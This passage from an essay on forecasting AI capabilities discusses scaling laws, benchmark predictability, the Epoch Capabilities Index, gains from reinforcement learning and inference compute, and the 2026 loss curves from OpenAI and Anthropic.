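Here $Q$ is the accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. The curve has the same shape as the one in the mirage paper, with compute in place of model size. If a series of models scores 20% at some level of compute and 40% at ten times that level, the formula predicts 59% at a hundred times the original level and 74% at a thousand times.

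Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs, then used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their predictions were off by 2.0% of the true score on average, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. In a separate test across all twelve benchmarks, the average error was 4.7%, but the error was 10% on mathematical word problems and 13% on one coding test.

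Those predictions are good, but they extrapolate only a short distance. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 6.7 is about 14 months of growth, and the largest run used less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The fit left out results within five percentage points of chance because they were too noisy, so it can't predict when an ability that no model yet shows will appear. It also has to be redone for different training text. When the researchers trained on general web pages alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

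### Learning from other people's models

A forecaster outside the large companies can't train 130 models but can use published ones. However, some developers get more capable models than others from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) deals with this by describing each model by its benchmark scores instead of its compute.

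One study collected the benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families and found that three underlying quantities explained about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% alone, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. Within each family, general ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The study then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict performance on a harder task from the three quantities.

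Ruan and colleagues tested whether a curve fitted to weak models could predict how strong ones would perform. They used four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, including two-digit multiplication and unscrambling words. The predictions were accurate even when the models used for the fit scored only slightly above chance. Wei and colleagues had only a few models spread over a wide range of compute, and an S-curve with so few points looks like a jump. Ruan and colleagues also used models that did much worse than GPT-4 to predict how well it would do as an agent, a system that acts over many rounds. They published their curves before newer models came out. Four months later they checked the curves against 20 models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and the predictions held up well.

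This is the strongest evidence that abilities follow a pattern. But the method predicts one score from others, so it can't give a date without a separate forecast of how those others will rise. The forecaster also needs models that already score a little above chance.

For safety, it is often most useful to know how well the best post-trained version of a model could do. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained in different ways by different people. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. At $10^{24}$ operations, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on PhD-level science questions.

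On four of the six benchmarks, the curve fitted to one period's models also fit the next period's. The share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the curve kept rising over time, so a forecast based on the older curve would have underestimated newer models trained with the same compute. These results show that the curves are fairly stable over time, but not how far they can be extended to larger training runs, because Zhang and colleagues tested them only within the range of compute they had already observed.

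The newest approach uses a neural network instead of a chosen formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the histories of 144 training runs. The network receives a model's scores from the first fifth of its training, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Over 66 tasks its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves, even though those curves were given the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with its 80% ranges containing 78% of the outcomes.

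Hu and colleagues gave one version of the network only the average token probability and another only past scores. The version without loss information did better on eight of the ten benchmarks they report separately. Average loss may therefore add little once a forecaster knows how the ability has been improving. But this method needs data from the first part of the training run it is predicting, which makes it more useful to a developer deciding whether to continue training than to someone estimating a date years ahead.

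### Why many scores resist prediction

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong answer 0.8%, with the rest going to words that are not among the choices. A larger model gives the correct answer 2% and that same wrong answer 3%. The larger model's loss on the correct answer is much lower, but it gets the question wrong.

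Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how the choice of score affects the link between compute and performance, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely for about 90% of the questions. That fell to 40% when they compared the correct answer with the other choices, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the link further. Smooth scores such as the Brier score remove artificial jumps, but the Brier score did not restore the link. This limits the advice in the earlier mirage paper, because a smooth score isn't always easy to predict.

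In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often the relation between loss and score is regular. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend.

The choice of text used to measure loss could even reverse a conclusion. When researchers compared two training corpora, one seemed to give better results on a question-answering task if they measured loss on web text, but the other seemed better if they measured it on computer code. The same set of common-sense questions gave a clean curve in one study and an erratic one in another that used a different number of answer choices.

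The 39% figure describes one collection of tasks and models, so it isn't a general rate. One task showed no trend in a second study but a clear one in the first, where the models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also expect better methods to remove some of the irregularity. Apple's results look better partly because the team fitted each benchmark separately, included code and mathematics in the training text and discarded scores near chance. Those choices are sensible, but a forecaster can make them only for abilities that models have already begun to show.

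### Whether any regularity governs new abilities

Some sceptics share MIRI's view that scaling laws provide little information about ability. They add that there is no pattern to which new abilities appear, so past growth is no reason to expect more.

The scaling laws from OpenAI and DeepMind are formulas for loss, but the claim that new abilities can't be predicted is too strong. Ruan and colleagues predicted several of the abilities that had seemed least predictable, and their curves held for models built later. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Results on individual problems could still be erratic while the total followed the curve.

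The sceptics have a stronger case about abilities that no model has shown. Each of these successful predictions relied on weaker models with some measurable success at the task. When every model scores zero, nobody can reliably predict the scale at which that will change. Ganguli and colleagues add that people may not know what to test, because a model accepts any input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. The sceptics' thesis is therefore too broad, because specific abilities are often predictable once they have begun to appear, though mostly unpredictable before that.

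No scaling law predicts when unseen abilities will appear, so the range of dates should be wide in both directions. Some could arrive soon, even if current models lack them. GPT-3 failed on Word in Context, but one more large increase in compute showed that this wasn't a limit of the method. Other abilities may take much longer, since some tasks in the Lourie study never improved with scale.

For an ability that has begun to appear, the invented 50-step task shows roughly how large the margin of error is. If the forecaster misjudges the required error per step by a factor of two, the estimate of the compute needed is off by a factor of ten. That shifts the forecast by 1.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year, or by 10 to 12 months if better methods also cut the compute needed by a factor of two to three each year. There is no comparable way to calculate a margin for an ability with no measurable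 success.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are also poor tools for long forecasts. A test hard enough to be informative one year may be too easy two years later, and old and new models then have no useful test in common. Epoch AI built the ECI to address this problem. It puts 41 benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

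The method gives each model one number for its capability, $C_m$, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$ that sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score follows an S-curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A computer program looks for the model ECIs, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 130 should score about 12% on it, a model at 140 should score 50%, and a model at 150 should score 88%. Models that have been scored on both an older and a newer benchmark link the two, so the program can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on the same scale even if they were never scored on the same benchmark.

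The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Ten points always mean the same change in the formula, but their effect on a score depends on the benchmark. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the scale can also be used to extrapolate capability over time and to notice when progress speeds up, which is difficult with benchmarks that saturate.

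Models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, so one number can describe a model fairly well. The first of Ruan and colleagues' three quantities captured about four-fifths of the variation in their data, but a dangerous ability may lie in the remaining fifth. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. A model built for biology or for finding software flaws could therefore cross a dangerous threshold well before one would expect from its ECI. ECI also can't be worked out from loss alone, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 showed.

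## Adding reinforcement learning and longer thinking at use

A projected loss leaves out the gains from post-training, longer reasoning, repeated attempts and tools such as web search, so a forecaster has to add them separately. They can raise ability without changing the loss, because developers measure loss on existing text, where the base model has no chance to think first or try again. Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

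### Equal loss, unequal ability

The clearest comparison is between GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length first. The losses come from Pachocki's post for OpenAI. The scores of 127 and 149 come from Anthropic. Kaplan replied to Pachocki twelve days later and compared OpenAI's losses with scores on an internal version of the ECI. An account in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures:

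| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model's expected score rises from 7% to 86% when its capability rises from 127 to 149. Epoch AI's public ECI also gives reasoning models high scores, with o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, so Anthropic's scoring method doesn't explain the high scores.

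GPT-4.5, a larger model that answered directly, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. Two models are too few to establish a rate, but a forecaster extrapolating from loss at that rate would have expected a score of 149 at a loss of about 0.84. o3 reached that score at a loss of 0.90, so the critics of the narrow reading are right about this case.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

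Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes the comparison with GPT-4 less certain if the published losses don't correct for the change. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 avoids this problem because both came after the change.

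### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure in which the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and a checker rewards the correct ones. If a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The procedure subtracts this average from each reward, so each success counts as 0.75 and each failure as −0.25. It then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less probable.

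If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a 5% success rate, the chance is 56%. Better pretraining can therefore make reinforcement learning more productive, because the model starts out able to solve more problems at least occasionally.

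Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the results depend on compute. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training collection. The share of correct attempts followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $R_C$ is the rate after $C$ units of reinforcement learning compute, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The example below uses invented values, with a starting rate of 25%, a ceiling of 61%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and $B = 1$.

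| GPU-hours | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 61% |

A forecaster who saw only the first two rows would underestimate the later gains. Assuming that the rise from 43% to 58% would repeat would lead to the opposite error, a prediction of 72% at a million hours, which is above the ceiling.

The performance ceiling depends on the model's size and how it is trained. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers to compute the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early gains but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A curve fitted to one model is therefore of little use for predicting its successor's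 ceiling.

The curves were accurate when extrapolated a short way. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the run's course up to 100,000, a twofold extrapolation. But OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, so even one generation of models can go well beyond the range tested.

It is also hard to predict how training on one subject will affect performance on another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. They also derived two approximations for how performance changes with more compute, an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. How well each predicted later performance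 depended on the training problems and the test subject.

Epoch AI says the faster progress since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. A program can test whether a software exploit works, but advice on growing a pathogen is much harder to check automatically. A forecaster should therefore expect reinforcement learning to help more directly with software exploits than with pathogen advice.

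### Reasoning, repeated attempts and tools

A model can also do better on a task if it has more inference compute. One way to use it is to write a longer chain of reasoning before answering. Toby Ord, who also questioned the pretraining laws, compared published charts and found that 100 times as much inference compute commonly raises a benchmark score from 20% to 80%. If success follows an S-curve against the logarithm of compute, this means that each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by four:

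$$\frac{p}{1-p} \propto C^{0.6}$$

A score of 20% rises to 50% with ten times the inference compute, 80% with a hundred times, and 94% with a thousand times. A forecaster can use such a curve to adjust a score predicted at one inference budget to another budget.

The slope varies by task. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Ord's rule would have predicted almost 99%. Forecasters should fit the curve to tasks similar to the dangerous one, rather than assume that spending more on compute will always bring success.

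A user can run a model many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The user still needs a way to recognise a success, so this works best when a test can identify it.

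Estimates based on average success rates overstate how much repeated attempts help when some problems are much harder than others. On BoxNet, a planning task, the original Qwen model tested by Cheng and colleagues succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts each. It solved only 34%, because it had almost no chance on some problems however often it tried. A forecaster should measure the success rate at the number of attempts an attacker could make, instead of calculating it from the average for single attempts.

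After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the same model solved 9.9% of BoxNet problems in one attempt and 51% in 1,024. On many mathematics tests, however, the trained model outperformed the original with one attempt but did worse with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues attribute both results to a change in how often the model uses each strategy. In one comparison, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from 16 attempts by the original, though the original might have found it with more attempts. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning could therefore have been achieved by running the original model many times. A forecaster who adds the full gain from training to the full gain from repeated attempts will overestimate their combined effect.

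**Tools.** A program can carry out some steps far more reliably than a model can. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 0.5% of its attempts. If a program does 40 of those steps without error, the model has only ten left and finishes 35% of its attempts. A tool can also report a mistake in time for the model to correct it. Tools have no general scaling curve, because a search engine or code interpreter isn't a quantity that a developer can increase tenfold. The forecaster has to test the model with the tools its users would have, and allow for better ones later.

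### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

A comparison like the one between GPT-4o and o3 shows that the gain can be large, but a forecast needs a yearly rate. Ivanov estimated one from 19 open-weight reasoning models, released from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. These were all the models with a known ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for Ivanov's machine. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after its training cutoff, adjusted the losses for differences between tokenisers, and fitted a straight-line relation:

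$$\text{ECI} = a - b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The date coefficient, $c$, is the yearly gain in ability for models with the same loss, and it was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so the gain at fixed loss was 52% of that rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text, computer code or a mixture of other texts.

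These figures allow a rough estimate of the error in the narrow reading. At 13.3 points a year, a gain of 27 points takes two years. Ivanov's estimate leaves 48% of that progress for lower loss, and if only that part continued, the same gain would take a little over four years. Using the ends of the estimate's interval instead gives about three years and about eight years. A forecaster who has already predicted an ECI score from loss can correct it by adding 6.9 points for each year ahead. A forecaster who extrapolates the ECI over time shouldn't add anything, because the past trend already includes these gains.

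Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, especially if companies agreed to cap loss and put all their effort into other improvements. Open-weight models may also improve partly because their developers train them on answers from stronger closed models, which the leading company can't do. That would make the open-weight rate too high for the frontier.

The estimate could also be too low, because all 19 models could already reason, so it leaves out the first jump from direct answers to reasoning. Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points in the eight months from version 3.5 to 3.7, with no change in loss, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which came out less than a year earlier. But Kaplan picked these examples because the losses matched and the scores didn't, so they aren't a fair sample of closed models. The 6.9-point rate is a reasonable central assumption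 for the frontier, with a wider interval than Ivanov's.

### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Ord argued in October 2025 that gains like these would soon become too expensive. The published training charts for o1 and o3 suggested that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the compute through reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times for the same gain through longer reasoning. At that rate, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute only doubles the odds of success.

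| Increase in compute | Score with longer reasoning | Score with more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 10× | 50% | 33% |
| 100× | 80% | 50% |
| 1,000× | 94% | 67% |
| 10,000× | 98% | 80% |

Ord thinks one reason is that an attempt thousands of tokens long may earn only one reward, whereas pretraining has a correct answer for every token. For the same compute, reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information to learn from. Ord attributes most of the improvement to teaching the model to make good use of longer reasoning. In one early example, the reasoning model wrote about 30 times as many tokens as the base model, and that extra length accounted for most of the increase in its score. The company has to pay for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

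To compare this with pretraining, Ord used estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute gives about the same gain as 100 times the training compute, which was the step between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4. Reinforcement learning takes twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so one such step would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

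Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning used so little to begin with. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. If the two are equal, as xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 roughly showed, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought there might be one more jump after GPT-5 that needed little extra compute. With pretraining compute apparently stalled too, Ord expected slower progress and later dates for advanced AI.

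OpenAI's scores are consistent with diminishing returns. They rose 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, then 6.5 points from o1 to o3, which used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. At that rate, a company relying on reinforcement learning alone would have to increase that compute about 140-fold a year to gain 14 points a year.

One reply is that developers can make reasoning cheaper by letting a model think for a long time, keeping its successful answers, and training a model to reach them in fewer tokens. Most of the computation needed to find a good answer then happens during training, so later users pay less. Ord's comparisons are consistent with this, since o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to do equally well, and o3 about three times as many as GPT-5. The price of matching o3 on PhD-level science questions also fell about 750-fold in under 18 months,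 though cheaper chips and competition contributed. Ord is right that long reasoning is expensive when an ability first appears, but the cost has fallen afterwards.

Another reply is that charts from 2024 and 2025 reflect the recipes of those years. Khatri and colleagues' results support this, because changing the recipe or the base model raised the performance ceiling and reduced the compute needed. Diminishing returns remain a problem, though, because performance still levelled off under each recipe in their fits.

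The models of 2026 are evidence against Ord's expectation of slower progress. OpenAI's best released model scored 149 on Anthropic's index in April 2025 and 176.4 in November 2026, a rise of about 17 points a year. The latest score may be too low, because Anthropic tested OpenAI's models only in their public configurations. According to Epoch AI, the public ECI frontier rose 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

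Ord's account of reinforcement learning itself could still be correct, because pretraining began to improve again. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from 0.902 for o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the rise in scores doesn't show how much of the gain came from each stage of training. But gains at almost constant loss continued. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, released two months earlier, with a loss only 0.002 lower.

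According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Grok 4 took about five times that amount. Companies evidently found a way to improve their models without the enormous reinforcement learning runs that Ord considered unaffordable. Kaplan attributes this progress to better algorithms.

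A recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning roughly doubled the pace of progress at OpenAI and Anthropic, once at each company. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise faster in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each then followed a roughly straight line. If this is right, forecasters should assume that the faster pace will continue, but not that it will double again. This interpretation rests on sparse data, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI help with research.

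### Stating the inference budget

A forecast should specify how much the user spends on each attempt, how many attempts they can make, and who could afford it. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack task 20% of the time with $100 of inference compute, and its success rate follows Ord's typical curve for reasoning.

| Spending per attempt | Success rate | Average spending per success |
|---|---|---|
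| $100 | 20% | $500 |
| $1,000 | 50% | $2,000 |
| $10,000 | 80% | $12,500 |

If attempts are independent and failures don't harm the attacker, many short attempts are a better use of money than one long attempt. Ten $100 attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success, while a single $1,000 attempt has a 50% chance. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the attacker gets only one try, and the expensive setting is worth more. An organised criminal group could spend $10,000 on attacking a valuable target, but most individuals could not.

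The date also depends on whose budget the forecaster assumes. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, an attack that costs $10,000 will cost $100 after about 1.8 years. Roodman and Bye found a slower rate of 4.7-fold a year two years after a level of performance first appears. At that rate, the same drop would take three years. A state or large company could therefore have a reliable version of the ability two or three years before an ordinary user could afford it.

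A developer can have a capability before the public can buy access to it. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above its best released model. At a rate of 14 points a year, that is a lead of about six months.

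## Testing the projection against the loss curves of 2022 to 2026

Companies rarely publish the losses of their frontier models, so forecasters had little to check their projections against until OpenAI published its loss curve on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December. A forecaster could have projected these losses by extending their past trend, or by calculating them from the growth of compute and the efficiency gains from better methods. At the end of 2025, extending the trend would have badly underestimated the next year's progress. The second method would have overestimated progress for almost three years before then.

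### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published a chart of the losses of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra and a model that OpenAI has so far kept internal. OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are far below the value of about 1.9 that the Chinchilla formula gives for large models, and the two scales can't be compared.

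Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor. By a theorem of Claude Shannon's, a program can store a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model gave it a probability of $p$, so better predictions make a smaller file. Dividing the loss by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it to bits. The last column below gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

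| Model | Loss | Bits per token | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 1.26 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 1.10 | 47% |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | 50–51% |

According to overfeed.news's account of the post, a model with a loss of about 0.76 on this scale started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI also thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself is conceivable as soon as 2027. Lorica adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those advances.

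The link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematics was noticed afterwards, and the model could also reason at length, which its loss doesn't reflect. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is more interesting because it is a prediction, but it is hard to score because "transformative" could describe many things. A forecaster would learn more from a predicted score on a named test, such as the share of a set of cyberattack tasks that a model with a loss of 0.69 would complete.

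### The break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, excluding the internal model, and joined them at the date that gave the best fit, February 2026. Before then, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Other fitting methods give accelerations from fourfold to tenfold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

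The forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. The table shows how long the loss would take to fall from 0.76, roughly that of GPT-6.2 Astra, to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's window. The middle row uses the average rate from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a fall of 0.229 in about four years.

| Trend | Fall per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.69 | Date, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 0.022 | 3.2 years | Early 2030 |
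| Average since 2022 | 0.057 | 1.2 years | Early 2028 |
| Since the break | 0.156 | 5 months | Spring 2027 |

Because of the break, a forecast made from the old trend at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong. The lowest loss of any released OpenAI model was then 0.876, for GPT-4.5. With loss falling by 0.022 a year, a model at 0.761 would have been due in early 2031, but OpenAI released one in November 2026. The forecast would have been more than four years too late, even though it predicted only loss, not abilities.

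Few models lie beyond the break, so the new slope is uncertain, and one more model could change the estimate considerably. Don't Worry About the Vase dates the start of the improvement to GPT-5.3, but also notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. If so, about four-fifths of the fall since GPT-5.2 came after GPT-5.5. A straight line through the points hides this unevenness.

### Working forward from compute

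A forecaster with the scaling formula would have expected much faster progress than the old trend showed. Suppose that OpenAI's effective compute had grown tenfold a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, with physical compute growing fivefold and better methods halving the compute needed. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss is then multiplied each year by

$$10^{-0.178} \approx 0.66$$

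so it falls by about a third. OpenAI hasn't published an irreducible loss for its test, but the figure must be below 0.68 if models are ever to get there. At least 0.23 of GPT-4's loss was therefore reducible, and the projected losses follow.

| Date | Projected from compute | Lowest loss of a released OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.91 (starting point) | 0.91 |
| End of 2025 | 0.75 or lower | 0.876 |
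| November 2026 | 0.73 or lower | 0.761 |

By the end of 2025 the projection was too low by at least 0.12. The fall in loss in 2026 reduced the gap to as little as 0.03, but if the irreducible loss is 0.5, the gap shrank only from 0.24 to 0.17. On this calculation, OpenAI's sudden acceleration looks more like a partial return to the expected curve than a departure from it.

The most likely mistake is the assumption about compute. Fivefold growth describes the industry's largest training runs, and any one company can fall behind. Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4 suggests that OpenAI did. The exponent may also be wrong, since Hoffmann's team fitted it to ordinary text, and code could behave differently. Either way, this is evidence for the opposing worry about scaling laws. A forecaster who made every correction that critics of the narrow reading ask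 for would have expected OpenAI to reach a loss of 0.76 by late 2025, about a year before it did.

### Why the trend broke

The most specific explanation comes from gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for the two years before that. On gw's account, solving this problem let the company apply two years of accumulated methods together and use computers that its earlier runs had not fully exploited. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a large training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises Cotra and Denain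 for leaving it out.

Two years of progress at tenfold a year would increase effective compute a hundredfold. OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.90 at the end of 2025. Under the corrected Chinchilla exponent, lowering that to 0.761 takes 11 times as much effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.5 and 270 times as much if it is 0.68. A hundredfold backlog falls within that range, so it is plausible, but many other explanations would also fit. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to decide between them.

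AI help with research may also have contributed, but a sharp break can happen without it. As nostalgebraist points out, nobody credited AI help for the jump in OpenAI's ECI trend in 2024, when coding agents were not yet good enough.

Other explanations concern the measurement, such as the change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published losses don't correct for it and each new token covers 5% more text, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a 5% higher loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to 0.861 in GPT-4's units, which would mean real progress between the two models despite the apparent standstill. This could make the trend before 2026 look too flat, but it can't explain the fall in 2026. That would need another change of tokeniser, to one with shorter tokens.

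A larger share of code in the training text would lower the loss on OpenAI's test more than the loss on prose. Raschka lists the amount of code in the mix among the unglamorous choices that can still bring gains. The improvement would be real, but narrower than it appears on the chart. It would matter for cyberattacks and automated AI research, which depend on code, but much less for help with biological weapons.

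Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the shortage explains the break. Random error is an unlikely cause. If the errors on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2 and the test contained only 100,000 tokens, the standard error of the average would be about 0.006, while the fall is about 0.14. The true standard error is larger because tokens from the same file aren't independent, but much of it cancels in comparisons between models because they are all tested on the same text. The more serious possibility is that one company's code is unrepresentative, and adding more of its code wouldn't fix that.

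### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss curve provides a partial check, because it comes from another company's models and test text. It runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's most capable internal system. Faisal explains that only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses its own data and units.

METR, which employs Cotra and Denain, added a comment on this curve to its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

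This makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenAI's test produced the whole break. It also supports gw's account, since a company that had kept improving its pretraining would have a smaller backlog to release. But some of the acceleration seems common to both companies, which a backlog at OpenAI can't explain. Larger runs, better methods and AI assistance could still explain that part.

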